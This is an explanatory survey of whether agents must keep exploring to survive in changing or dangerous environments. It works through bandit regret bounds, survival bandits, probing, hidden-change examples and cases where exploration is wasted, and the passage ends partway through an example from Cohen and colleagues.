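# Does Survival under Unknown Risks Require Agents to Keep Exploring?

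## What do exploration, survival and unknown risk mean?

In the study of decision-making, exploration means choosing an action for what it may reveal, even though another action looks better now. A diner who tries an unfamiliar restaurant instead of a favourite is exploring, while one who returns to the favourite is exploiting, or using what experience has already taught. Most researchers who study this choice look for ways to gain the most in the long run. Fewer study how to survive. An agent that stops trying alternatives may miss a change in its surroundings that later kills it, but an agent that keeps trying them may die in one of the trials. The problem arises for plants in an unpredictable climate, for aircraft controllers, and for AI systems whose designers remove exploration to make them safer.

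### Agents, policies and bandits

An agent is anything that repeatedly chooses an action and then observes some of the result, such as a foraging bird or a trading program. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed so far. "Try each restaurant twice, then keep going to the better one" is a policy that includes learning. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a fixed policy can prescribe very different behaviour after a short history than after a long one. An agent can therefore stop exploring halfway through its life without changing its policy.

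The simplest setting in which exploration matters is the bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the arm it chose. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news website that picks one headline for each visitor and observes whether the visitor clicks. The click doesn't show how the visitor would have responded to a different headline, so a site that always shows the same one cannot discover a better one.

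Researchers usually score a policy by its regret, the reward lost compared with a stated benchmark. Suppose one arm gives an average reward of 0.6 a round and the other 0.5, and an agent pulls the worse arm in 30 of 100 rounds. Its expected regret is 3 against the benchmark of always pulling the better arm.

An environment is nonstationary if its payoffs or dynamics change over time, as readers' taste in news does. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) study payoffs that stay constant between breakpoints, which are unknown times when the payoffs jump. For example, a radio user may be looking for a free channel while other traffic shifts. They prove that policies with the best rate of regret when payoffs never change can have high regret once breakpoints occur.

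Whether an environment counts as changing can depend on how it is described. In *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) imagine one arm that always pays 1 with probability 0.8, and a second arm whose probability of paying is redrawn before every round as either 0 or 1, with equal chances. The second arm can be described as changing every round or as a fixed coin that pays half the time, and no observation can tell the agent which description is right. Regret also depends on the choice of benchmark. An oracle that knew each draw in advance would average 0.9 a round, while an agent without that knowledge can average at most 0.8, so against this oracle even the best agent has a regret of 0.1 a round forever. Exploring can't reduce that regret, because whatever the agent learns about the second arm is out of date one round later.

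### Ruin, traps and survival

Regret measures a bad round only as lost reward. Ruin is a state, such as death or an exhausted budget, after which the agent can no longer act. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, add ruin to the bandit problem. The agent starts with a budget, adds each payoff to it (payoffs may be negative), and must stop as soon as the budget falls to zero or below. Their examples are an investor who runs out of money and a drug trial that has to halt because the patients are doing too badly. With a small budget, no policy is completely safe. If every round wins or loses one unit and the best arm wins 60% of the time, an agent with a budget of 3 has at least a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of losing its first three rounds and being ruined, whichever arms it picks.

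A trap is a set of states that an agent cannot leave after entering. A cleaning robot that falls down a flight of stairs may go on cleaning the lower floor, but it cannot get back upstairs. Ruin is the most extreme kind of trap. Cohen and colleagues observe that much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. Under that assumption every mistake is recoverable, so guarantees that rely on it may fail where an agent could die.

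Maximising average reward and maximising the chance of survival can require different actions. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, less one point for every time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip, and the safe one earns 80. Yet a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and its expected lifetime earnings are about 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

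In the delivery case, the agent errs by considering one trip at a time. If it added up expected reward over a long enough life, it would choose the safe route. Baumann and colleagues also discuss a game in which even the expected total is a poor guide to a typical player's result. A player stakes everything on a fair coin, round after round. Heads adds 50% to the player's wealth and tails removes 40%, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or about 0.95 per round. This factor is the geometric mean growth, the typical growth per round when gains and losses multiply. Almost every player ends up close to zero, while a very few enormous fortunes keep the average high.

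Survival can also be the goal itself. In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) defines the objective as the probability of surviving many future steps. This probability is a product of the chances of surviving each step, so Yoshida uses the logarithm of each chance as the reward, which turns the product into a sum that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. Strictly, the learner then maximises a lower bound on the original objective. The measure ignores whether the agent does anything useful, so a delivery robot that never leaves its depot may score perfectly. It is still the right measure for asking whether exploration keeps an agent alive, provided one states the period over which the agent has to avoid ruin.

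### Exploration, hedging and probing

People use "exploration" for at least three practices. In the strict sense, it means trying something to gain information that the agent can use in a later decision. The choice of what to try may still be partly random. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* distinguishes random exploration, in which an agent now and then picks an option it rates lower, from directed exploration, in which it considers how uncertain it is about each option.

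Hedging means keeping varied types or behaviours in a population so that some survive any change, whether or not anything is learned. It can look just like random exploration. For example, some of a plant's seeds may sprout this year while others wait. Biologists call this bet-hedging or, as *Bet-hedging as a complex interaction among developmental instability, environmental heterogeneity, dispersal* records, "adaptive coin flipping". The parent plant doesn't learn which seeds survived, and it adjusts nothing. When a plant does alter its form in response to conditions, biologists call it plasticity. One way to tell hedging from exploration is to ask what would happen if nobody ever learned how the unusual choices turned out. Random exploration would then have only drawbacks, whereas hedging would keep its whole value. Hedging also protects the lineage while many of its members die, so it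 does little for an agent that exists in one copy.

Probing is the control engineer's form of exploration: deliberately disturbing a system to learn how it responds. For example, a driver might tap the brakes on a wintry road to test the grip. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, traces the idea to the control theorist Feldbaum, who noticed that a controller of an imperfectly known process must both steer the process towards the goal and perturb it to learn how it behaves. Feldbaum called this dual control.

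The two jobs can conflict. In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) studied a small system in which the strength of the input's effect is unknown. A large first input gives a better estimate of that strength for later use, but it also makes the immediate result less predictable, because uncertainty about the strength matters more when the input is larger. They call the resulting preference for small inputs caution, and the best first input balances it against probing for a better estimate.

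### Learning without trying

An agent can learn from its usual behaviour without exploring, and what it learns this way is called passive information. Slivkins contrasts the news website with an investor who buys one stock each morning and sees in the evening how every stock moved, and so doesn't need to buy a stock to learn about it. A shop setting the price of a song falls in between, because a sale at one price implies that the customer would also have bought at any lower price, but not whether they would have paid more.

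Some facts can be learned only by trying. One of the three researchers behind the *Curiosity* paper recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not find out any other way.

Whether an agent learns enough from its usual behaviour depends on what that behaviour is. Bar-Shalom and Tse call such learning "accidental learning" and simulated seven versions of their small system. In six of them, the controller learned something about the strength of its input from ordinary steering, and caution outweighed probing. In the seventh, the controller's starting estimate of that strength was zero. Four of the five control methods compared then applied no input in the first period, because on that estimate an input would achieve nothing, and so they learned nothing. Their average cost was 24.1,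 compared with 17.6 for the best first input.

Waiting for ordinary behavior to reveal an unknown may also take too long in an emergency. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) concedes that a driver's normal use of throttle and brake may eventually reveal an unknown parameter of the car, but argues that the controller should act deliberately to learn it.

### Degrees of ignorance about danger

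In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where one can measure the odds, and uncertainty, where one cannot. The delivery robot's 1% chance per trip is a risk in Knight's sense. Someone taking a new drug that might damage the liver faces a known kind of danger with unknown odds, because nobody has yet measured how often the damage occurs.

A third kind of danger is one the agent has not conceived of at all. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) gives the example of a person buying insurance who is unaware of some of the things that could go wrong. The paper distinguishes an agent that is simply unaware from one that knows there are possibilities it has not thought of. Only the second has a reason to search, and the paper models this search as a special "explore" action that may reveal a new option. Whether the agent can ever learn to act nearly as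 well as possible depends on how likely the search is to succeed. Even after finding five options, an agent may not know whether a sixth exists.

Halpern and colleagues concentrate on unknown actions and treat unknown states as a lesser problem, because an agent that arrives in a new state can work out there what to do next. This reasoning holds only if the agent survives arriving. If a state is lethal and the agent doesn't know it exists, the warning has to come from elsewhere. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) describes one such source, an expert who tells the agent about factors it had not foreseen, so that it does not have to discover them itself.

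### A hidden change and a dangerous test

An invented example shows how these distinctions affect survival. An agent has to last 100 periods. In each period, there is a 1% chance of a hidden change that kills the agent ten periods later, unless a test reveals it in time for the agent to respond. The only other possible threat to the agent is the test itself.

An agent that never tests survives if no change occurs in the first 90 periods, since a later change would kill it only after the 100 periods are over. The probability of this is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. An agent that tests at the end of every tenth period catches every change in time. If each test kills it with probability *d*, it survives all ten tests with probability (1 − *d*)¹⁰. For *d* = 1% that is 90%, more than double the chance without testing. For *d* = 10% it is 35%, which is worse than never testing. The two agents are equally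 likely to survive when *d* is about 8.6%.

Each test guards against changes during one ten-period stretch. The chance of at least one change in such a stretch is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, so a test is worth taking if its risk of death is lower than that. The break-even point for the whole schedule is somewhat lower because the tenth test, in period 100, can prevent only deaths that would come after the count ends.

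The agent in this example knows all the odds, but testing can still save it because it doesn't know whether a change has already happened. If *d* were unknown, the agent could learn little about it from its own record, which never contains a fatal test. Even if *d* were 10%, more than a third of all agents would survive ten tests.

Now suppose that the change is visible without a test. An agent that only watches for it survives for certain, while one that tests every ten periods survives with probability (1 − *d*)¹⁰, so testing only adds risk. Suppose instead that the change stays hidden but kills after two periods rather than ten. A clean result now covers only two periods, so the agent has to test fifty times, and testing improves its chance of survival only if *d* is below about 2%.

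Before recommending that any real agent explore, one would want to know whether the danger is hidden from the agent during its usual activity, whether the information would stay useful long enough to justify the effort and risk of getting it, and whether the agent can survive the test.

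## What does an agent lose by ceasing to explore in a changing world?

The clearest proof that not exploring harms an agent comes from bandit theory. In the proof, an agent has found a good arm and now rarely tries the others. If one of those improves, the agent's ordinary experience doesn't change, so it may miss the improvement for a long time. The delay depends on how often it still tests the arms it has rejected.

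### How UCB rations its tests

Upper confidence bound (UCB) policies are a standard method for bandits whose payoffs never change. One version, UCB-1, starts by playing every arm once. In each later round, it plays the arm with the highest score, which is the arm's average payoff so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the bonus can be √(log *t* / (2*n*)), where *t* is the number of the round, *n* is how often the agent has played that arm, and log is the natural logarithm. In round 1,000, an arm with 10 plays has a bonus of 0.59, and one with 100 plays has a bonus of 0.19.

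The agent can therefore choose an arm next either because it has given high rewards or because the agent knows little about it. An arm's bonus shrinks when the agent plays it and otherwise grows very slowly, in proportion to the square root of log *t*.

Suppose the best arm has an average reward of 0.5, and the agent has played it so often that its bonus is negligible. A poor arm averages 0.3. UCB-1 then plays the poor arm only while that arm's bonus exceeds 0.2, which means while it has been played fewer than 12.5 × log *t* times by round *t*. That allows about 86 plays by round 1,000 and only 173 by round 1,000,000. The round number must grow by about 8% between one test of the poor arm and the next, so the wait is about 80 rounds at round 1,000 and more than 80,000 at round 1,000,000.

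If payoffs never change, exploring this sparingly is right. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no strategy can systematically keep its regret below a certain multiple of log *T*, where *T* is the total number of rounds, as Baudry, Russac and Cappé (2021) recall in *On Limited-Memory Subsampling Strategies for Bandits*. UCB's regret grows at this logarithmic rate.

### The price of rare tests

An agent that explores this little can lose a lot in a changing world. Garivier and Moulines proved this in 2008 by comparing a world where payoffs never change with one where a poor arm becomes the best for a while and then reverts. For any policy, expected regret in the changing world is at least a constant times the number of rounds, *T*, divided by the policy's expected regret in the unchanging one. A policy that lowers its regret in the unchanging world by testing poor arms less often therefore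 risks more regret if one of those arms improves.

The proof divides the *T* rounds into blocks of equal length and lets the poor arm improve during one block, picked at random. The other arms' rewards stay the same, so the agent can detect the change only by playing the improved arm during that block. Suppose the policy plays the poor arm *N* times in total when nothing changes. If there are many more than *N* blocks, most contain no such test. Even with somewhat fewer blocks, the few tests in a typical block are too noisy to reveal the change. An improvement lasting about *T*/*N* rounds can therefore go unnoticed, and the agent loses the difference in reward in each of those rounds. The theorem follows because *N* is proportional to the reward the policy gives up by testing.

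The constant is larger if the arm improves by more, and smaller if a single play reveals the change more clearly. The theorem also requires the policy to play the poor arm more than a handful of times but not in a large share of the rounds. The published version, *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2011), keeps the form of the theorem but changes a numerical factor in the constant from 32/27 to 2/3. The last line of the published proof supports a factor of at most 16/27, so the bound's growth with *T* is more reliable than its exact size.

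UCB plays a poor arm about log *T* times, so its regret in the world with the hidden change is at least of order *T*/log *T*, which is nearly proportional to its lifetime. For any policy, the product of the two regrets is at least a constant times *T*, so every policy has regret of at least order √*T* in one of the two worlds.

Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, a logarithmic number of tests is about 14, which leaves average gaps of 71,000 rounds in which a change can go unseen. With 1,000 tests, the gaps shrink to 1,000 rounds. The agent then loses about as much to testing as it would to a missed change, and further tests would increase the larger of the two losses.

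Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, finds the same trade-off even when payoffs have no noise. One arm always pays the same amount, and the others pay less until one of them jumps above it at an unknown time. Without noise, the agent can recognise the improved arm after testing it once. The policy Zhang analyses tests a random alternative with a small fixed probability in each round and stays with an improved arm once it finds one. Zhang proves that no policy can beat this trade-off by more than a constant factor.

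Suppose an agent chooses between two arms for a million rounds. The familiar arm gives 0.5 points per round and the other gives 0.25, rising to 0.75 if it improves. An agent that tests the other arm an average of 14 times loses only 3.5 points if nothing changes, but if the arm improves early, the agent loses about 17,900 points on average before it notices. An agent that averages 1,000 tests loses 250 points if nothing changes and at most about 500 if the arm improves. An agent that never tests loses no points if the arm stays the same and up to 250,000 if it improves.

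### Forgetting as a way to explore

UCB can be adapted to a changing world by discarding old observations or reducing their weight. Sliding-window UCB computes each arm's average and bonus from the last τ rounds only. If the agent stops playing an arm, that arm's old plays drop out of the window, *n* falls, and the bonus rises until the agent tries the arm again. Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, instead multiplies the weight of every past observation by a factor slightly below 1 in each round, so old plays lose influence gradually.

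Garivier and Moulines proved that both methods come within a logarithmic factor of the √*T* lower bound if one sets the window or the discount using the number of rounds and changes. For a million rounds with two changes and payoffs between 0 and 1, their formula gives a window of about 5,300 rounds, so the agent has to return to every arm at least once in that many rounds.

If changes keep coming at a steady rate, the window has to stay short however long the agent runs, and the average loss per round never falls to zero. With one change every 10,000 rounds, the formula gives a window of about 600 rounds. Ignoring constant factors, the agent keeps playing a wrong arm in about 3% of rounds.

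Sometimes the agent's own learning causes the change. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies discounted UCB to language model post-training, where each option's value depends on model parameters that training keeps changing. What the algorithm has learned about an option gradually goes out of date, so it has to keep trying every option.

### A missed improvement and a slow retreat

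In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines, three arms give a reward of 1 or 0 over 10,000 rounds. Arm 1 gives a 1 with probability 0.5 and arm 2 with probability 0.3. Arm 3's probability starts at 0.4, jumps to 0.9 at round 3,000 and falls back to 0.4 at round 5,000. UCB-1 detects the jump very quickly, but after the fall it takes a very long time to return to arm 1. The discounted and sliding-window versions lose much less time adjusting to the changes.

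UCB-1 detects the jump because it is still testing arm 3 often enough. Arm 3 starts only slightly worse than arm 1, and the jump comes after only 3,000 rounds, so according to the bonus formula UCB-1 has tested arm 3 roughly 200 times by then. If arm 3 were much worse or the history much longer, the tests would be further apart and UCB-1 could miss the jump, consistent with the theorem.

The slow retreat after round 5,000 has a different cause. The agent plays arm 3 in almost every round, so it sees the fall at once in its own payoffs. But UCB-1 averages over the arm's whole history. After 2,000 plays at 0.9, it would take 8,000 plays at 0.4 to bring the average down to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds remain. Arm 1's bonus brings the switch forward somewhat. The agent already has the evidence it needs but gives too much weight to old data, so it needs to discount that data faster. More tests of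 other arms would do little to help.

An agent can also explore too little even if it forgets quickly. Baudry and colleagues describe a policy that keeps only a limited number of the latest payoffs from each arm. These payoffs are all recent for an arm in constant use but may be very old for a neglected one, so the policy adapts far too slowly if the neglected arm suddenly becomes the best. They fix this by limiting memory by time instead, with a sliding window, which makes the policy return to neglected arms.

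### Many small changes

Counting breakpoints gives small and large changes equal weight, and a slow drift may consist of thousands of small ones. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, instead limit the total change. They add up the largest change in any arm's average payoff from each round to the next, and this sum may not exceed a variation budget *V*. With *K* arms and *T* rounds, every policy then has a worst-case regret of at least order (*KV*)^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3), and they give a policy that achieves this up to a factor logarithmic in *K*.

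The exponents come from an environment that changes in the worst way its budget *V* allows. Time is divided into batches of length *L*, and in each batch one randomly chosen arm is better than the rest by a small amount ε. With a fixed number of arms, the agent needs about 1/ε² observations to find the better arm, so if ε is about 1/√*L*, the batch ends before the agent can be sure which arm it is. Each of the *T*/*L* batches uses up about ε of the budget, so *V* is about *T*/*L*^(3/2), and ε is therefore about (*V*/*T*)^(1/3). The agent loses ε in a constant fraction of the *T* rounds, so its total loss is of order *V*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3).

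Over a long life, this regret is larger than √*T*. With *T* at a million, *V* at 1 and two arms, it is about 12,600, ignoring constants, against 1,000 for √*T*. Many small shifts, each too slight to identify before the next one, can cause more regret than a few large ones. Besbes and colleagues describe a tension between remembering and forgetting, because a long memory reduces the noise in the agent's estimates but fills them with outdated payoffs. If *V* grows in proportion to *T*, the regret does too, and information may become outdated too fast to be worth gathering.

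### Looking for changes without knowing how many there are

The methods described so far require advance knowledge of how much the world will change, which a real agent seldom has. An agent can instead look for changes directly, using a change detector. The detector splits an arm's record into an older and a newer part, at every possible point, and checks whether the two averages differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the policy discards the old data and starts learning again. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) uses a detector that does not require the smallest change of interest to be specified. The paper studies both resetting every arm after a detection and resetting only the arm that changed.

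A change detector gets data about an arm only when the agent plays it, so these methods also force the agent to sample neglected arms. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) combines a change detector with an ordinary bandit policy and divides the resulting regret into regret from the delay before an alarm, from forced exploration and from ordinary learning. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) reduces forced exploration over time and restarts it after each alarm.

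In *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm with an Unknown Number of Distribution Changes*, Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019) gave the first policy with nearly optimal regret when the number of changes is unknown. With *L* changes over *T* rounds, its regret is of order √(*LT*), up to logarithmic factors. But many changes do not matter to the agent, such as a poor arm becoming slightly less poor.

Suk and Kpotufe (2022), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, therefore count only significant shifts, which occur when every arm has built up a substantial loss at some point since the last such shift. As long as one arm has avoided such a loss, the agent doesn't need to start over. Their policy, META, drops arms that do badly and brings all of them back for occasional replays. Longer replays can reveal smaller differences in payoff, but they are scheduled less often. Over a million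 rounds without a restart, the schedule contains on average about 500 replays of 16 rounds and about 31 of 4,096 rounds. The replays of each length add regret of order √*T* in total, so checking for small changes adds about as much regret as checking for large ones.

Recent work has extended these guarantees. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) applies the idea of significant shifts to problems with infinitely many arms, where the agent can try only a sample. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) studies bandits in which an action's loss is a linear function of its features. It settles a long-standing open problem with an algorithm that achieves the optimal rate without being given the number of changes, even against an adversary that reacts to the agent's choices. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously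 in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) achieves the best rates against both the best fixed arm and the best arm at each moment, but its algorithm must be given the number of changes, and the losses must be free of noise.

The lower bound still applies to all of these methods. An agent using them doesn't need to know how often the world changes, but it still loses payoff by testing when nothing is changing. Zhang shows that, even without noise, a policy that does not know how much payoffs will vary must in the worst case do worse than the best guarantee available to one that does, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the fourth root of *T*.

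The bound is limited by its assumption that an arm can improve while the rewards from the agent's usual arm stay the same. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study changes that affect all arms together, as when a fault in a factory shifts the readings of many sensors. The agent can then notice the change on the arm it is already playing. Their policy uses no forced exploration, and its regret grows only as log *T* when nothing changes. In a control problem, *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) likewise detects changes from the outputs of ordinary operation instead of from exploration.

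### What the bound implies for survival

In the theorem's changed world, the agent's usual arm is as good as before, so the agent only misses a gain. A shopkeeper who never discovers a cheaper supplier may earn less than he could for decades without going bankrupt. So the theorem alone does not prove that agents die when they stop exploring.

Missing an improved arm affects survival if that arm would have saved the agent. Suppose an animal lives in a habitat where each round has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being fatal. A second habitat, once poor, becomes permanently safe, and a single harmless visit is enough to show this. If the animal visits at random times, averaging 14 visits per million rounds, it has a 41% chance of finding the safe habitat before it dies. If it averages 1,000 visits, the chance is 98%.

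Often the threat is a decline in what the agent already relies on. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* notes that algorithms for changing bandits explore poor arms to track a possible increase in their value. The agent needs no such exploration to detect a fall in the value of the arm it is using, because it sees the fall in its payoffs. But it may not have time to search for a replacement afterwards. If one of ten alternatives is good and the agent can try only five before it starves, a search that begins after the collapse succeeds half the time. By exploring earlier, the agent could have learned which alternative was good, provided the information was still current. An agent with enough reserves to try all ten could wait until the collapse to search.

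Regret can also rank dangers wrongly. Under Suk and Kpotufe's definition, a switch to a new best arm that is better by 0.1 is not significant if it reverses within about 100 rounds, because the agent loses little reward in that time. But the switch would matter if staying with the old arm for that long could kill the agent.

An agent may need to explore more to survive than to limit lost reward. A schedule of about √*T* tests over *T* rounds balances the two kinds of lost reward, but the gaps between tests grow as *T* grows. If hidden changes kill after a fixed delay, as in the earlier example, the gaps must stay short. With a delay of 100 rounds, 1,000 evenly spaced tests over a million rounds would reveal only one in ten changes before they killed the agent. Catching them all would take 10,000 tests, and an agent that lived twice as long would need twice as many.

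## When is exploration wasted or unnecessary?

The lower bound for changing bandits depends on an improvement that the agent cannot detect by pulling its usual arm and that lasts long enough to be worth finding. If either condition fails, the agent may give up reward to explore and gain nothing from it.

### Information that expires before use

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) describes a game with two coins. At each step, the player tosses one of them and wins a dollar if it lands heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time, and the player knows this. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. After each step there is a 99% chance that a fresh coin from the bag takes its place, and the player doesn't see the swap.

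One toss of the second coin reveals which kind it is, but the player can't use that information to do better. Even after a head, the chance of a head on the next toss is only 50.5%, so the first coin is still far better. Tossing the second coin costs 49 cents on average. The best policy is to always toss the first coin, which earns 99 cents a toss.

Thompson sampling, a popular bandit method from 1933, does much worse. In each round, the agent draws one possible version of the world at random, according to how likely it thinks each version is, and takes the action that would be best in that version. An arm the agent knows little about sometimes looks excellent in the draw, so the agent tries it. Such trials become rare in an unchanging world, where evidence builds up and the draws settle near the truth, but evidence never builds up in the coin game. In at least 49.5% of rounds, the agent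 draws a world in which the second coin always lands heads, so it tosses that coin. It earns at most 75 cents a toss.

The loss can be larger if there are many coins of the second kind and only 1% of those in the bag always land heads. With 500 coins, at least one of the unknown coins looks perfect in more than 99% of draws. Liu and colleagues show that, with enough coins, Thompson sampling earns at most 2 cents a toss.

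They trace the failure to low information durability, meaning that a reward seen now is a poor guide to later rewards. In the two-coin example, let *q* be the chance of a swap after each toss. A player who finds a coin that lands heads can stay with it until the first tail, gaining one cent a toss over the known coin. In a long game, this gain covers the cost of testing only if *q* is below about 1%. If *q* is zero, the player needs to test only once. If *q* is 0.1%, the player should retest the second coin from time to time. Above about 1%, the player should never test it. The right amount of exploration therefore rises with the rate of change at first, then drops to zero.

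Liu and colleagues propose predictive sampling, in which the agent instead draws a sequence of future rewards for every arm. It then calculates what each arm's average reward would be now if that future were the true one, and picks the arm with the highest. In the coin game, future tosses of the second coin provide little information about the coin now in play. The second coin's estimated reward stays between 24.5 and 75.5 cents whatever the draw, so the agent always tosses the first coin. If payoffs never change, a long enough future reveals each arm's average exactly, and predictive sampling behaves like Thompson sampling.

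Predictive sampling also adjusts between these extremes. In one class of problems, each arm's average payoff drifts around a fixed level, and γ is the share of the current deviation from that level that carries over to the next step. For an arm that the agent has not tried for a long time, the paper's formula gives draws with 90% of the variance they would have under Thompson sampling if γ is 0.99, and less than 1% if γ is 0.1, at the noise levels of one of the paper's simulations. An arm whose draws vary little rarely looks better than it is, so the agent seldom explores it. In simulations with two drifting arms, predictive sampling explored less than discounted and sliding-window UCB and earned more reward, although both UCB methods were tuned with the true number of changes.

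Predictive sampling needs a model of how the world changes, and it does not always account for how long information stays useful. For example, if an arm's payoff jumps to a new random value every τ steps and the agent observes it without noise, the method treats the arm the same on most steps whether τ is 5 or 500.

### Information that changes a later choice

Durable information is also worthless if it would not affect any later decision. Song, Russo and Pacchiano (2026), in *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits*, build an algorithm on this idea. In each round it chooses the mix of arms that maximises expected payoff plus σ√(2*KI*), where σ measures the noise, *K* is the number of arms, and *I* is how much the next payoff should reduce the agent's uncertainty about which arms will be best in later rounds. They prove an upper bound on the algorithm's regret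 that is twice the known bound for Thompson sampling, so its advantage lies in particular kinds of problem.

In the simplest of these, a new coin flip each round sets the two arms' chances of giving a point to either 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.4. No observation helps with any later round, so *I* is always zero and the algorithm always plays the first arm, averaging 0.35 points a round. Thompson sampling plays both arms equally often and averages 0.325.

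The opposite case has six arms and a change after round 50 of 100. In the first half, one of the first five arms yields 0.9 on average and the sixth always yields less. But the sixth arm's average reward encodes which arm will yield 3.0 in the second half, when all the others yield 0.5. Trying the sixth arm loses about 0.4 points, while a wrong choice after the change loses 2.5. The new algorithm tries the sixth arm early and finds the best arm almost immediately after the change. Thompson sampling doesn't seek out the sixth arm, because that arm is never the best one in the first half. Predictive sampling would almost never choose it either, because in nearly every future it draws, one of the first five arms has a higher estimate for the current round.

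The algorithm can use the code only because its prior already links the two halves. An agent facing a danger it has never modelled cannot tell which of its poor options would reveal that danger.

### Variety from outside

If an agent's circumstances vary enough, it can learn about every option without ever choosing one just to gain information. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some facts about the situation, called the context, before each choice. A doctor may know a patient's age and blood pressure, for instance, before choosing between two treatments. Exploring could mean giving a patient the treatment that looks worse, which may be unethical. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) therefore studied a greedy policy, which always picks the option that looks best for the case at hand.

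In their model, a treatment's expected result is a weighted sum of the patient's features, with separate unknown weights for each treatment. The greedy doctor estimates the weights by ordinary regression on past patients. If patients vary enough, each treatment looks better for some of them, whatever the current estimates are. The doctor therefore keeps giving each treatment to a varied group of patients, and both sets of estimates keep improving.

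The formal condition is covariate diversity. It requires that when any flat plane through the origin divides the space of context vectors *X* in two, the contexts on either side still vary in every direction. More exactly, for either side, the average of the matrix *XX*ᵀ over all contexts, counting those on the other side as zero, must have a smallest eigenvalue of at least λ, where λ > 0 is the same for every plane. Each treatment then goes to at least a share λ/*x*² of patients, where *x* is the length of the longest context vector. With two independent features that are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, λ is 1/2 and *x*² is 2, so each treatment goes to at least a quarter of the patients.

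Bastani and colleagues prove that with two treatments, the greedy doctor's regret over *T* patients grows only as log *T*, provided that not too many patients would do almost equally well on either treatment. No policy can achieve a better rate, so deliberate exploration could at most improve the constant factor. With more treatments, or without covariate diversity, the greedy policy achieves this rate only with some probability, and its expected regret can grow in proportion to *T*.

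Covariate diversity is a demanding condition that fails if the context includes a constant term, which would let one treatment have a baseline advantage with every patient. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, point out that the condition requires each action to be the better one in a constant fraction of rounds. In their own model, the same action can be best every time. All actions share one set of unknown weights, so trying one teaches the agent something about the others, and a small random disturbance shifts every context. They prove that a greedy agent's regret then nearly matches that of any other algorithm on the same problem, because the greedy agent's data would be enough to simulate a run of the other algorithm, slowed down by some factor. The guarantee weakens as the disturbances get smaller.

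There is some evidence that real data often vary enough to make exploration unnecessary. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison in which a greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

A decision-maker seldom knows in advance whether contexts will vary enough. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts greedy and uses the contexts and rewards it has seen to test whether its estimates are converging at the best possible rate. When some arm has not received varied enough cases, the test fails and the algorithm switches to a standard method that explores. If covariate diversity holds, it will most likely never explore.

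These results all assume that contexts come from one fixed distribution and that each option's effects stay the same. Suppose a clinic sees two kinds of patients, and treatment A works for the first kind and B for the second. If the second kind stops coming, the clinic stops giving B. It loses nothing at first, because its old estimates are still right. But if B later becomes the better treatment for everyone, the clinic has no way to find out, like a bandit agent with a hidden improvement. Its regression, like UCB-1, would also be slow to register a change in A.

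### Stopping for good

A Bayes-optimal agent assigns a probability to every world it considers possible, updates these probabilities as it learns, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward. It usually gives less weight to rewards in the distant future. Such an agent explores only when the expected gain from the information exceeds the reward it gives up to get it, so it may eventually stop exploring for good.

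Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the change never happening, 1/4 to it happening at step 0, 1/12 at step 1, 1/24 at step 2, and so on. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, and values are scaled so that receiving 0.5 forever has a value of 0.5.

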